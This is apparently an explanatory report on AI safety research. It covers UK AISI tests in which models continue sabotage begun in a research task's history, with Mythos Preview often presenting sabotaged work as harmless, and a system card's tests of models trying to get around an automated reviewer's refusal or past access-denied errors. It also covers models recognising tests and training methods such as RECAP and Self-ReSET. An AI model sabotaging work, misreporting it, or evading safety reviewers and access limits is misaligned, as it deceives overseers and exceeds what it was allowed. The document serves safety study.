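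Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented the work as harmless in its output in 65% of cases, despite discussing the sabotage in its reasoning. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was between 5% and 8%. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference.

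Both results can be true of the same model because the tests start from different histories. A model that never begins sabotage from a clean history won't produce a history containing sabotage on its own, so tests from clean histories don't measure how it would act after sabotage has begun. The 7% rate matters only when something else creates such a history. If one research task in 1,000 began with sabotage already in its history, the rate would add seven cases of continued sabotage per 100,000 tasks.

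UK AISI cautions that models may never encounter such histories in real use, although one model could inherit another's work in a company that runs several together. The institute says a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but that this link is unclear. The scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real deployment data when asked, so they may have behaved differently because they recognised a test.

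The number of scenarios also limits what the clean result can show. Even if the 297 scenarios were a random sample of real research tasks, observing no sabotage in one run of each would establish only that the true sabotage rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The Astra system card describes tests that start from more ordinary problems. In one, the task begins just after an automated reviewer has blocked an action as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the task begins after the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI's researchers built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra had not been trained on them. A random sample of tasks would contain far fewer of these moments, and a test that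 began every task from scratch would include them only if the model reached them.

### Training models to recover

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training changes the start of a reply more than the later parts, and so covers states in the middle of a reply less well. One remedy is to start some training episodes in those states. Kakade and Langford's restart distribution served the same purpose for robots.

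Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how the opening of a model's written reasoning affects the safety of its answer. Given 313 harmful requests, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 72% safely when it reasoned from the beginning, but only 35% when it had to continue reasoning begun by a smaller, less safe model. The smaller model improved from 14% to 51% when it continued the larger one's reasoning. The requests and each model's parameters stayed the same, so these changes came from the opening of the reasoning.

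RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning in which about half of the safety-related episodes begin with flawed reasoning written by another model. That reasoning leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model earns it only by departing from the flawed reasoning. The other episodes start normally.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, an 8-billion-parameter model answered safely 79% of the time from flawed starts and 97% from normal ones. With RECAP, these figures rose to 98.7% and 99.7%. The model also answered more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on one test of this rose from 78% to 92%. A 14-billion-parameter model improved just as much from flawed starts but did not improve on that test, where its score was already 97%.

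When every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning for the model to continue, the model did worse than when trained on a mix of starting points, apparently because it had no practice at starting safely on its own. Kakade and Langford recommended mixing restart distributions for a similar reason. Models trained to continue sound reasoning were less safe than models trained without any supplied reasoning, since they could earn the reward by continuing what they were given.

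Reasoning borrowed from another model may differ from the mistakes a model makes itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its starting points from the model being trained. A monitor marks where the reasoning first becomes unsafe as the model writes it. Self-ReSET stores the reasoning up to that point and later trains the model to continue from there, rewarding it for reaching a safe and helpful answer. The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries, so the starting points reflect the model's current mistakes. DAgger also trains a model on states it reaches itself, but it relies on an expert's labels, while Self-ReSET needs only a judgement of the final answer.

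Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a test of unfamiliar, deliberately misleading requests, their method led to safe answers 77% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 82% for RECAP. On plainly harmful requests, the two were often close, and RECAP did slightly better in some cases. This fits the idea that starting training from a model's own mistakes helps most when the model will face situations nobody prepared it for.

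Recovery was much less reliable when the harmful purpose emerged gradually, which made the flawed reasoning hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the models from such starts. After training with Self-ReSET, the models gave safe answers in 23.5% and 37% of cases. No other method exceeded 3% for the first model or 10.5% for the second. The improvement is large, but most answers were still unsafe. These tests also involve answering requests, so success in them doesn't show that a model would notice sabotage in a long research task it had taken over.

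Developers can also teach recovery before the usual safety training begins. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, insert a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so of the text from which a model first learns language. The training text ends after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop when its own writing turns unsafe. In one experiment with small models and invented medical facts, Li and colleagues removed all text that explained how to cause harm. The models could still work out harmful answers from the remaining facts, and they gave them in 31% of tests that began partway into a reply. Adding the verdicts reduced this to 8% without lowering accuracy on safe questions. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.
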